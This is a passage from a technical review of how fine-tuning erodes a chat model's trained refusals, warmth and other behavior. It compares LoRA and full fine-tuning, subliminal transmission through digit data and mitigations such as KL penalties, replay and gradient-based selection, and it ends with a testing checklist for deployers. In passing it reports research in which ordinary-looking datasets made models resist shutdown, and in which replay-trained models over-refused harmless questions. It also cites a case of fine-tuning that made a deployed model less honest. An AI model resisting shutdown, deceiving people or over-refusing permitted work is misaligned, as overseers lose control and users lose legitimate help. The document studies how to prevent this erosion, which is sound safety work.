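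*Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) found that 46 of 64 studies proposing improvements to LoRA reported results at a single fixed learning rate. The paper also compared nine of the proposed variants with ordinary LoRA over a wide range of learning rates. The best rate differed by as much as a factor of ten between methods, but when each method used its own best rate, their scores were within 1–2% of one another. The paper measured only how well the models learned the new task, so the methods could still differ in how much they disturb other behavior.

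### The dispute over LoRA rank

Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning a LoRA artifact because it depended strongly on rank and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The table shows how often, in percent, Qwen2.5-7B students named their teacher's favorite animal.

| Teacher's animal | Original model | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 10.7 | 39.0 | 12.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
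| Wolf | 8.9 | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 10.3 |
| Eagle | 4.7 | 16.6 | 22.8 | 21.1 | 71.9 | 6.5 |

Transmission for each animal peaks at its own rank and weakens on either side, forming an inverted U. Plain gradient descent and Muon, another optimizer, gave results similar to AdamW's, so the optimizer was not responsible for this shape. But every rank used the same learning rate of $2\times10^{-4}$.

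A later reply repeated the experiment with the same model but tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, discarding models that no longer wrote coherent text. It reproduced the inverted U at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-4}$, but with tuned rates, models trained at low ranks acquired the preference. With 10,000 examples, rank 256 and full fine-tuning still produced no preference at any learning rate, because the dataset was too small. With 250,000 examples, models at every rank acquired the preference, and full fine-tuning approached the same level as the dataset grew to a million.

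At high ranks, forty passes over 10,000 examples raised transmission, but not to the level reached with two passes over 25,800 distinct examples. The direction of the rank effect also varies. When students learned an owl preference through DPO on selected preference pairs, higher-rank students mentioned owls more often in stories, but this trend did not appear when they were asked for a favorite animal in one word.

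Given the reply, it is hard to call subliminal learning in general an "artifact". Nief and colleagues' narrower finding still holds, since transmission does depend on rank at a common learning rate and with 10,000 examples. Both sides studied an implanted animal preference, so neither result shows whether a model returns to its SFT checkpoint.

The dispute matters to a test of reversion mainly when the SFT checkpoint generates the digits. If the model reverts by learning from that checkpoint's digits, full fine-tuning may need hundreds of thousands of different examples before the reversion is visible, and a null result with 10,000 would be weak evidence against it. If preference-trained behavior erodes under any training, the variety of the digits should matter much less than how far the weights move. Comparing many passes over a small digit file with two passes over a large one could distinguish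 these explanations.

Some apparent null results could also come from how answers are sampled. In one full fine-tuning run in the reply, the model's probability of saying "cat" rose smoothly from the start, but the rate of "cat" in sampled answers stayed near zero for about a thousand steps and then jumped, because the sampling settings excluded unlikely words. A study of warmth or refusal should record probabilities as well as sampled answers.

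High-rank training may have changed the students' preferences even though it failed to transmit the teacher's. In the table, students of the cat-loving teacher named cats less often at rank 128 than the original model did, which would mean they drifted away from the teacher. This reading is uncertain because the original model named cats only about 1% of the time in the reply, which used its own sampling settings.

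### LoRA against full fine-tuning

Many people expect adapters to protect a model's existing behavior. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (Sheikh, 2026) cites a 2024 result by Biderman and colleagues that LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning. Several comparisons support the claim that it forgets less. For example, *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) added safety training to reasoning models. Full fine-tuning made the models safer but reduced their reasoning accuracy, while LoRA reached comparable safety and kept most of the accuracy.

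*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports an especially large difference between full fine-tuning and LoRA. Mou and colleagues used SFT to teach Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests, with no other training data. The model's score on a knowledge test fell from 54.5 to 9.3 after full fine-tuning, but only to 53.5 with LoRA. Both versions resisted almost all attempts to get around their refusals. The drop to 9.3 may exaggerate how much the fully fine-tuned model forgot, because Mou and colleagues found that such models often refused harmless questions too. The two methods also used different learning rates.

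Their DPO results look more like a trade-off between learning the new behavior and preserving existing abilities. Full fine-tuning cut Qwen2.5-7B's rate of harmful answers on one set of such attempts from 40.1% to 16.0%, but its math score fell from 71.2 to 66.4. LoRA kept the math score at 71.6 but reduced harmful answers only to 29.4%. *Finetune Once* (2025) similarly describes LoRA as reducing forgetting but performing worse than full fine-tuning in specialized domains unfamiliar to the model.

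Tuning the learning rate can also remove the difference in learning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared the two methods on classifying prompts as safe or unsafe. Each method scored about 84% at the learning rate selected for it, and LoRA's result varied much less between seeds than it had at the earlier rate. The paper tested a classifier rather than a chat model and did not measure forgetting.

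A low rank does not reliably protect refusals either. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B with rank-8 adapters on school math, sentiment labels or code, and both models then complied with harmful requests more often. None of the three datasets concerns harm, so they are fairly close to empty data, though the caveat about learned compliance from the earlier math experiments also applies here.

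A fair comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning would tune the learning rate for each, stop training when both have learned the new data equally well, and then measure what else has changed. None of these studies made this comparison for preference-trained behavior with the SFT checkpoint as a reference, so LoRA's smaller side effects may only reflect smaller or gentler updates.

### Repeated solutions make a fragile adapter

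How an adapter acquired a behavior can matter as much as the settings of the later training. Sheikh trained rank-32 adapters for the base model Qwen3.5-9B on the model's own correct solutions to math problems. Every version was trained for 140 updates at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$. The first version used 579 solutions about eight times each, the second used 4,480 different solutions once each, and the third repeated the first version's problems just as often but with a new solution each time.

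All three then continued training on data that did not teach math. One stage was a single pass over 8,544 everyday instructions at the same learning rate. Two harsher stages each made twenty updates at three times that rate, one on the same instructions and the other on short programming puzzles with bare answers. The table gives percent accuracy on 221 competition problems, with the model's reasoning switched on.

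| How the adapter learned | Before later training | One pass of instructions | Twenty fast updates, instructions | Twenty fast updates, bare answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated solutions | 95.4 | 86.0 | 59.3 | 22.5 |
| Different solutions, once each | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| Same problems, new solutions | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 94.2 |

The models were almost equally accurate before the later training, so an ordinary evaluation would not have revealed the weakness. The third row shows that repeating the same text caused the weakness, not the small number of problems. The effect also appeared in two more 9B runs, in a larger Qwen model and in Nemotron 3 Nano, though its size varied greatly. A rank-128 adapter was no more robust.

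The displacement formulas don't fully explain this result. Sixty updates at $10^{-4}$ have the same learning rate times steps as twenty at $3\times10^{-4}$. Yet in the instruction runs, the fragile model lost 13.1 points more than the second version in the longer, slower run and 36.2 points more in the shorter, faster one. Noise would move the weights $\sqrt{3}$ times as far in the faster run, which fits the larger gap there. But under either formula, the full pass of 267 updates at $10^{-4}$ should move the weights further than the fast run did, and the loss was only 9.6 points. The size of the individual steps itself seems to matter, perhaps because a large step takes the model out of a narrow region of good settings where smaller steps would keep it.

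The ability was still there after the fast instruction run, since five updates on new math solutions closed 98% of the gap. Twenty updates on chat responses that contained reasoning but almost no mathematics worked equally well. Refusals recovered similarly quickly after fine-tuning on Alpaca.

These results concern a reasoning skill that the base model already had. The instructions and bare answers were not empty data for that skill, because training on them favors answering without reasoning first. When Sheikh let the models choose whether to reason, none of the 9B models tested after the fast instruction run still did, including the original base model. Preference training could be fragile in the same way if developers train on the same response pairs many times, but nobody has tested this. An easy test would be to train one model on repeated pairs and another on fresh responses to the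 same prompts, match the two on warmth and refusals, and then train both on digits.

### New and continued adapters

Sheikh's models continued training the adapters that held their reasoning. This is different from adding a new adapter to a finished chat model, as most digit experiments do. Let $W_{\text{pref}}$ be a preference-trained weight matrix and write $s$ for $\alpha/r$. A new adapter trained on digits gives

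$$W=W_{\text{pref}}+s\,BA.$$

Deleting $BA$ restores the preference-trained model. An experimenter can also multiply $BA$ by numbers between 0 and 1 to see how warmth and refusals change as the effect of the digit training is reduced. If someone has merged the adapter into the weights but kept a copy, subtracting $BA$ undoes the training apart from rounding errors.

Now suppose that preference training itself produced an adapter, $B_pA_p$, on top of the SFT checkpoint's weights. Continuing to train that adapter on digits changes it to

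$$W=W_{\text{SFT}}+s\,(B_p+\delta B)(A_p+\delta A).$$

Deleting the adapter now removes the preference training along with the digit training, leaving the SFT checkpoint, which has a reversion fraction of 1 by construction. Only a saved copy of the original adapter can restore the preference-trained model. The distinction matters in practice because Mou and colleagues propose keeping safety training in a detachable adapter as a patch. Someone who customizes a patched model should freeze the patch and train a second adapter beside it.

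A continued adapter may also be more vulnerable during training. Expanding $(B_p + \delta B)(A_p + \delta A)$ gives the original $B_pA_p$ and three new terms, $\delta B\,A_p$, $B_p\,\delta A$ and $\delta B\,\delta A$. The first new term responds to the same input features as the preference-trained adapter, and the second writes to the same output directions. A new adapter starts with a random $A$, so it has no built-in overlap with the preference training, although training on the digits can still create some.

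AdamW's weight decay shrinks every trainable weight slightly at each step. In a new adapter, this pulls the model toward its preference-trained weights, and in a continued adapter, toward the SFT checkpoint. With the 455 updates from the earlier example and a common decay coefficient of 0.01, decay would shrink the product $BA$ by less than 0.2%, too little to notice. The effect grows with learning rate, decay coefficient and training length, so it could matter in a long run with strong decay, regardless of the training text.

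No published experiment seems to have compared how preference-trained behavior changes when the same adapter is trained further and when it is frozen and a new one is trained. Sheikh's untrained base model received a new adapter and lost almost nothing in the single pass of instructions, but its earlier training also differed from the fragile model's. A clean comparison would start with two copies of a model with the same preference-trained adapter. In one copy, that adapter would be trained further on digits. In the other, it would be frozen and a second adapter of the same rank would be trained on digits. Both runs would stop at the same shift in digit probabilities.

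## Keeping preference-trained behavior through deployment fine-tuning

A company might fine-tune a chat model to label support tickets, fill in invoice records or write database queries. If only another program reads the output, a colder tone does no harm. Losing preference-trained behavior matters if the same model also talks to customers, or if someone can send it a request it should refuse. No experiment has measured how much of that behavior a model loses in this kind of fine-tuning, so the advice below rests mostly on refusal scores after training on semantically meaningful data.

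Those scores don't rank narrow outputs consistently. *Unforgotten Safety* gave base models safety training by SFT, then fine-tuned them on ordinary tasks. Llama 2 7B answered 66.0% of harmful requests unsafely after fine-tuning on school math and 46.4% after Python code, but only 6.2% after one-word sentiment labels. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that short answers did the most damage within a single dataset, Dolly. They ranked its examples by gradient norm, the size of the gradient each example produces in the original chat model. Examples with the largest gradients had answers averaging 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 tokens for those near the median. Many of the short answers were labels or brief facts.

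They then trained copies of two chat models on 3,000 examples of each kind.

| Model and training examples | Harmful requests fulfilled (%) | KL divergence from the base model | KL divergence from the original chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, largest gradients | 18.4 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, random | 12.7 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, near the median | 5.8 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, largest gradients | 15.1 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
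| Llama 3.1 8B, random | 9.8 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, near the median | 4.9 | 0.68 | 0.06 |

This is one of the few comparisons with an earlier checkpoint. Models trained on terse answers ended closer to the base model and further from the original chat model, which is consistent with reversion. But the table doesn't give the distance between the chat model and its base model, so it can't show how far any of the fine-tuned models moved back.

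The mild effect of sentiment labels in Llama 2 has at least two possible explanations. A model quickly learns to choose between two labels, and once the loss is low, further training changes the model little. Alternatively, the model may have answered harmful requests with a label, and the judge may have counted those answers as safe.

### Why filtering the data is not enough

Removing harmful training examples helps. When a tenth of the examples were harmful, the Llama 2 model trained on sentiment labels answered 78.3% of harmful requests unsafely instead of 6.2%. But a content filter only checks text for harm, and the change in behavior depends on how the training gradient affects the weights. The random digits that flattened models' animal preferences would pass such a filter, as would any other list of digits.

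*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a careful reader can miss how a dataset will change a model's behavior. The researchers chose eight target behaviors, such as resisting shutdown, acting distressed or writing as if in the nineteenth century, and searched for ordinary-looking datasets that cause them. In one of their four methods, a language model writes a short description of a dataset and another generates about 150 prompts and answers from it. The researchers train the small model Qwen3-1.7B on the result, score its behavior, and have the first model revise the most promising descriptions.

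The search produced 9,119 candidates. A judge not used in the search confirmed that 6,575 of them raised the target behavior above its usual rate. One dataset consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet the model trained on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies. For 20% of the collection, none of three GPT-5.6 models picked the target from the list of eight.

When 21 machine-learning researchers guessed which behaviors 64 of the datasets caused, 63% of their guesses were right. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because many datasets caused several of the behaviors. The best language model scored 86%, partly by often answering "resisting shutdown", which 67% of these datasets caused. Ye and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on these datasets made the model more willing to discuss shutdown, where it used to give disclaimers or stock refusals. If so, a wide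 range of everyday data eroded the same trained habit, though Ye and colleagues had no earlier checkpoint for comparison.

Because the researchers searched for datasets with side effects, they can't tell from the collection how common such datasets are. The effects were often modest, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the training. Still, 72% of the datasets also raised the target behavior in all five other models the researchers tested, including one eight times as large as the original. They also cite a case in which data meant to teach business skills to Claude Opus 4.7, a deployed model, made it less honest.

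### An annealed KL penalty

If the data can't guarantee safety, the training loss can at least discourage the model from changing. Yanagisawa and colleagues add a KL penalty that is strongest early in training:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta;t)=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta)+\lambda(t)\,T^2\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\sum_{k=1}^{|y|}\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi^{(T)}_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi^{(T)}_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big].$$

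Here $\theta_0$ is the chat model before fine-tuning. At each token of the training answers, the penalty compares the two models' predictions for the next token. The temperature $T=2$ flattens both distributions, so that less likely tokens count for more, and the factor $T^2$ compensates for the smaller gradients that this causes. With $E$ passes over the data and $t$ running from 0 to 1 over the whole of training, the weight is

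$$\lambda(t)=\begin{cases}\lambda_0, & t\le 1/E,\\[2pt] \lambda_0\left(1-\dfrac{t-1/E}{1-1/E}\right), & t>1/E.\end{cases}$$

They used $\lambda_0=1$ and three passes. The weight therefore stays at 1 during the first pass, falls to 0.5 by the end of the second and reaches 0 at the end of the third.

On number sequences from animal-loving teachers, the penalty cut the average gain in the teacher's preference from 3.0 to 0.2 percentage points. These figures average over checkpoints throughout training. The number experiments didn't test whether the student learned the task, so a penalty that simply prevented learning could have produced the same result. In the math experiments, which also measured task accuracy, the penalty reduced the average gain in the trait from 3.32 to 0.85 points, while accuracy on school math rose by 22.2 points, compared with 23.0 without the penalty. The penalty had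 a larger effect on Llama 3 8B's math accuracy, reducing its gain by 7.3 points.

Timing made a large difference when a teacher solved math problems in French and the student, Qwen2.5-1.5B, then answered English questions.

| When the penalty applied | Answers in French (%) | Math accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.5 | 29.3 |
| Never | 74.6 | 59.1 |
| First pass only | 7.3 | 56.4 |
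| First pass, then declining to zero | 5.5 | 51.8 |
| Throughout, at full weight | 4.3 | 38.2 |
| Last pass only | 39.1 | 42.0 |

The French percentages are averages over all of training, so the last row includes two passes with no penalty and probably overstates how much French remained at the end. Even so, the late penalty reduced math accuracy far more than the early one. Stopping training when the validation loss leveled off did not prevent the transfer of animal preferences.

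The method needs an extra forward pass through the original model at every step. If the fine-tuning uses a LoRA adapter, switching it off recovers the original model, so a second copy doesn't need to be stored. The main limitation is that nobody has tested this schedule on safety behaviors. Yanagisawa and colleagues tried to transmit misalignment, but their models did not reliably acquire it, so there was nothing for the penalty to suppress.

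### What a penalty on digit prompts can protect

When a company trains on digits, this penalty looks only at digit answers. It never compares how the two models greet a customer or respond to a harmful request. For a small change in the weights $\Delta\theta$, it is approximately

$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_{\theta_0}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big]\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F_{\text{digits}}\,\Delta\theta,$$

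where $F_{\text{digits}}$ is the Fisher matrix on the digit prompts, introduced earlier. The penalty therefore charges for a change in proportion to its effect on digits, whatever it does to other behavior.

In an invented example, one direction in weight space strongly affects digits, with an entry of 1 in $F_{\text{digits}}$, and does not affect warmth. A second direction barely affects digits, with an entry of 0.01, but controls warmth. Moving 0.5 along the digit direction incurs a penalty of $\tfrac12\times1\times0.25=0.125$. Moving equally far along the warmth direction incurs a penalty of 0.00125, a hundredth as much.

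The penalty can still help because keeping the digit predictions near their old values limits how much the model learns from the data, including any side effects. This would explain why it suppressed animal preferences without measuring them. But it can't help at the first step, because its gradient is zero while the two models are identical. It also conflicts with the task if the company needs the model to produce different digits from before.

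To protect warmth or refusals more directly, developers can compute the penalty on prompts that elicit them. They need only the prompts, since the original model supplies the answers and the probabilities that the fine-tuned model should match.

### Replaying earlier alignment data

*Unforgotten Safety* tested this approach along with several other methods from continual learning, the study of how to train a model on new tasks without losing old ones. Dark experience replay (DER) stores harmful requests, refusals and the original model's logits, the raw scores $z$ that it turns into probabilities. During fine-tuning it minimizes

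$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DER}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim\mathcal{B}}\big[\lVert f_\theta(x)-z\rVert^2\big],$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ is the stored set and $f_\theta(x)$ stands for the current model's logits.

A-GEM instead changes the gradient. It computes the gradient $g$ on the new task and $g_{\text{safe}}$ on stored refusals. If their dot product is negative, the update would make refusals less likely, so A-GEM removes the conflicting part:

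$$g\leftarrow g-\frac{g\cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{safe}}.$$

Refresh learning trains the model on stored refusals along with the new data, and adds a brief unlearning step to each batch to keep the model from memorizing the refusals.

Other methods need no stored examples during fine-tuning. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_iF_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{safe}})^2$ to the loss, which penalizes changes to the weights that matter most for safety. Learning without forgetting (LwF) keeps the model's last hidden states on the new task's prompts close to those of the original model. MagMax is applied after training and, for each weight, keeps the larger of the changes from safety training and from the new task.

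Each cell below gives the percentage of harmful requests that Llama 2 7B answered unsafely, followed by its score on the new task.

| Method | School math | Sentiment labels | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |
| Refresh learning | 0.2 / 22.0 | 0.2 / 87.3 | 0.0 / 20.1 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
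| EWC | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
| LwF | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| MagMax | 16.0 / 22.8 | 2.2 / 90.4 | 9.3 / 14.6 |

LwF shows that a constraint applied only to task prompts can preserve refusals, even when none of those prompts is a harmful request. This may work because a hidden state contains thousands of numbers and reveals changes that would not show up in the output probabilities. But when 20% of the math data was harmful, LwF's rate of unsafe answers rose to 55.6%, while DER's was 3.5%.

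Models trained with replay also refused more harmless questions, which these scores don't measure. In a run with 10% harmful training data, models trained with DER refused 9–16% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, compared with 1–3% for LwF and about 1% for plain SFT. The comparison doesn't include a refusal rate from before fine-tuning, so some of DER's excess caution may have come from the original safety training.

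The stored set can be small. These experiments used one safety example for every 20 task examples, or 250 for school math. With only 50 safety examples, unsafe answers rose from 2.3% to 3.5% in the run with 10% harmful data. A company that doesn't have the developer's alignment data could collect harmful requests and record the deployed model's answers. But stored refusals would protect only refusals, so the set would also need ordinary conversations to preserve warmth or directness. The experiments tested refusals learned through SFT, so it is unknown how well replay protects a manner learned through preference training.

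### Choosing which examples to train on

Bach and colleagues' method needs no safety data. For each batch, it computes every example's loss and drops the examples whose loss is more than one standard deviation from the mean. It then computes the gradient norms of the remaining examples and trains on those closest to the median, which make up a fifth of the original batch. Training takes about 1.5 times as long with this method.

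Three chat models were each fine-tuned on Dolly, then school math, then medical questions, then reading comprehension. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests the models fulfilled, averaged over the four stages.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
| Random fifth | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
| Fifth nearest the median gradient | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |
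| All examples, with a KL penalty | 33.5 | 43.6 | 17.8 |

The random fifth is an important control because training on less data already does less damage. Selection helped much more than reducing the data alone, and average task scores were at least as good as with random selection in the two Qwen models and slightly lower in Llama. Limiting the size of large gradients, without removing the examples that produce them, lowered Qwen2.5-7B's rate only to 31.2%. Keeping the examples with the smallest gradients protected refusals even better, but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

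The proposed explanation, that fine-tuning moves the model back toward its base model, is less certain than the result. Bach and colleagues report that gradients from the most damaging examples point slightly more toward the base model's weights, with a cosine of 0.119 against 0.104 in one part of Qwen's last layer. But training moves the weights in the opposite direction to the gradient, so a positive cosine would mean movement away from the base model. The measurement therefore doesn't support reversion unless the sign in their calculation differs from the published definition. The comparison of output distributions in the first table is better evidence.

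Selection may achieve little for a company whose training targets are all labels or digits, because the method compares examples only within a batch and all of them are terse. Writing the targets in a form closer to the model's usual answers, such as a short sentence that contains the label, might help more. Bach and colleagues attribute the large gradients to the mismatch between terse targets and the model's longer usual answers, but they did not test rewritten targets.

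### Changing the training objective

Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared six ways to train the same chat models on math, engineering, law and cybersecurity. Three were plain SFT, DPO and SFT with a KL penalty. Conditional fine-tuning puts a marker for safe or unsafe behavior before each prompt, and users then include the safe marker. Inoculation prompting adds an explicit request for bad behavior to half the training prompts, so that the model associates such behavior with the request. ORPO adds a comparison between a preferred and a rejected answer to the SFT loss:

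$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}-\lambda\log\sigma\big(\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big).$$

With 25,000 to 50,000 training tokens, the methods left models about equally vulnerable to prompts designed to get around their refusals. The results diverged from 200,000 tokens, the equivalent of one pass through 5,000 records of 40 tokens each. After training on 800,000 tokens of school math with ORPO, Llama 3.1 8B fulfilled 8.7% of harmful requests and scored 60.0% on math. With inoculation prompting, it fulfilled 9.3% of harmful requests and scored 73.5% on math.

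The protective methods do less well when results are averaged over all training lengths. On school math, ORPO had the lowest rate of harmful answers, 6.8%, and plain SFT had the second lowest, 8.5%. Inoculation prompting averaged 10.1%, and the KL penalty had the highest rate, 11.5%. On the other three subjects, the methods differed by less than two percentage points, within the margin of error. ORPO and DPO also trained on comparisons of safe and unsafe answers, which SFT did not, so the loss function alone can't account for ORPO's advantage.

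The KL penalty did better at limiting agreement with narcissistic, manipulative or callous statements. Agreement rose after long training with SFT, DPO and inoculation prompting, but not detectably with ORPO or the KL penalty. The penalty's weak effect on refusals may be due to its weight, which was only 0.001, compared with a starting weight of 1 in Yanagisawa and colleagues' experiments. The published formula subtracts the KL term, which would reward the model for changing. This is presumably a misprint, since Vennemeyer and colleagues describe the term as a penalty.

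These experiments and the results from Bach and colleagues give little reason to rely on a KL penalty computed on task data to preserve refusals. Replay has worked better, and it is easier to adopt because adding safety examples to the training file requires no change to the loss. In *Unforgotten Safety*, mixing in such examples kept unsafe answers between 5.8% and 7.2% when a tenth of the task data was harmful, compared with 77–87% without them.

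### What providers test

A company that uses a provider's fine-tuning service usually can't change the loss, so it depends more on testing. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide describes an automatic check that covers 13 categories, including hate, self-harm, violence and illicit advice. OpenAI blocks a tuned model if too many answers in a category fail, and tells customers to run their own evaluations too. None of the categories covers warmth, sycophancy or excessive refusal, so a model could still pass after losing much of its manner.

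Passing the safety checks once doesn't guarantee that a dataset will pass them again. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that a dataset that had passed later failed with the same seed and settings. According to the reply, OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this.

OpenAI is also closing its fine-tuning service. According to its *Deprecations* page, active customers can't start new fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027, but existing tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI also plans to shut down its evaluation platform on November 30, 2026, so customers who used it need to keep their test prompts and scores elsewhere.

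Microsoft described a similar check in 2025, which screened the training data for harmful content and then tested the tuned model in simulated conversations before it was made available. Google Cloud's *gemini tuning* page lists training and validation metrics, along with an optional evaluation service in preview. In the company's *Tuning API* example, the customer writes the evaluation prompt, and the metric shown is fluency. Such a test will detect a loss of caution or warmth only if the customer writes a prompt that checks for it.

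### A testing sequence

1. Record scores before tuning. Test refusals with and without a formatting instruction, harmless questions that sound dangerous, sycophancy, tone and the ability to follow a requested format. Save the answers as well as the scores. If the model refuses 90% of harmful requests, detecting a drop to 85% with 80% probability takes about 680 prompts, using a two-sided test at the 5% level and assuming that the answers before and after vary independently. If the developer has published the SFT checkpoint, test that too.

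2. Run an empty-data control. Train one copy on random digits or filler with the same settings and number of tokens as the real run. Train another on the real prompts with the targets shuffled among them, which keeps the output format but removes most of the task. If every copy loses the same behavior, the training settings are the likely cause. If only the copies trained on the company's format lose it, change the format. If only the real run does, examine the data.

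3. Start with a low learning rate and raise it only if the model fails to learn the task, because higher rates usually did more damage in earlier experiments. If the behavior still erodes, mix in about one replay example for every 20 task examples, covering ordinary conversation as well as refusals, and check that the model hasn't begun to refuse harmless questions.

4. Repeat the tests from the first step on at least two training runs with different seeds. Use the production chat template and at least one other. If the model can reason before answering, test it with reasoning on and off, since reasoning hid most of the change in Kaplan's experiment. Read a sample of answers to make sure that the model isn't responding to everything with labels or digits.

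5. Keep a way back. Store the original model and the adapter separately, and confirm that removing the adapter restores the recorded scores. On a hosted service, keep the original model available for as long as the provider allows. If the tuned model is needed only for labels or records, send it only those tasks and let the original model handle conversations.
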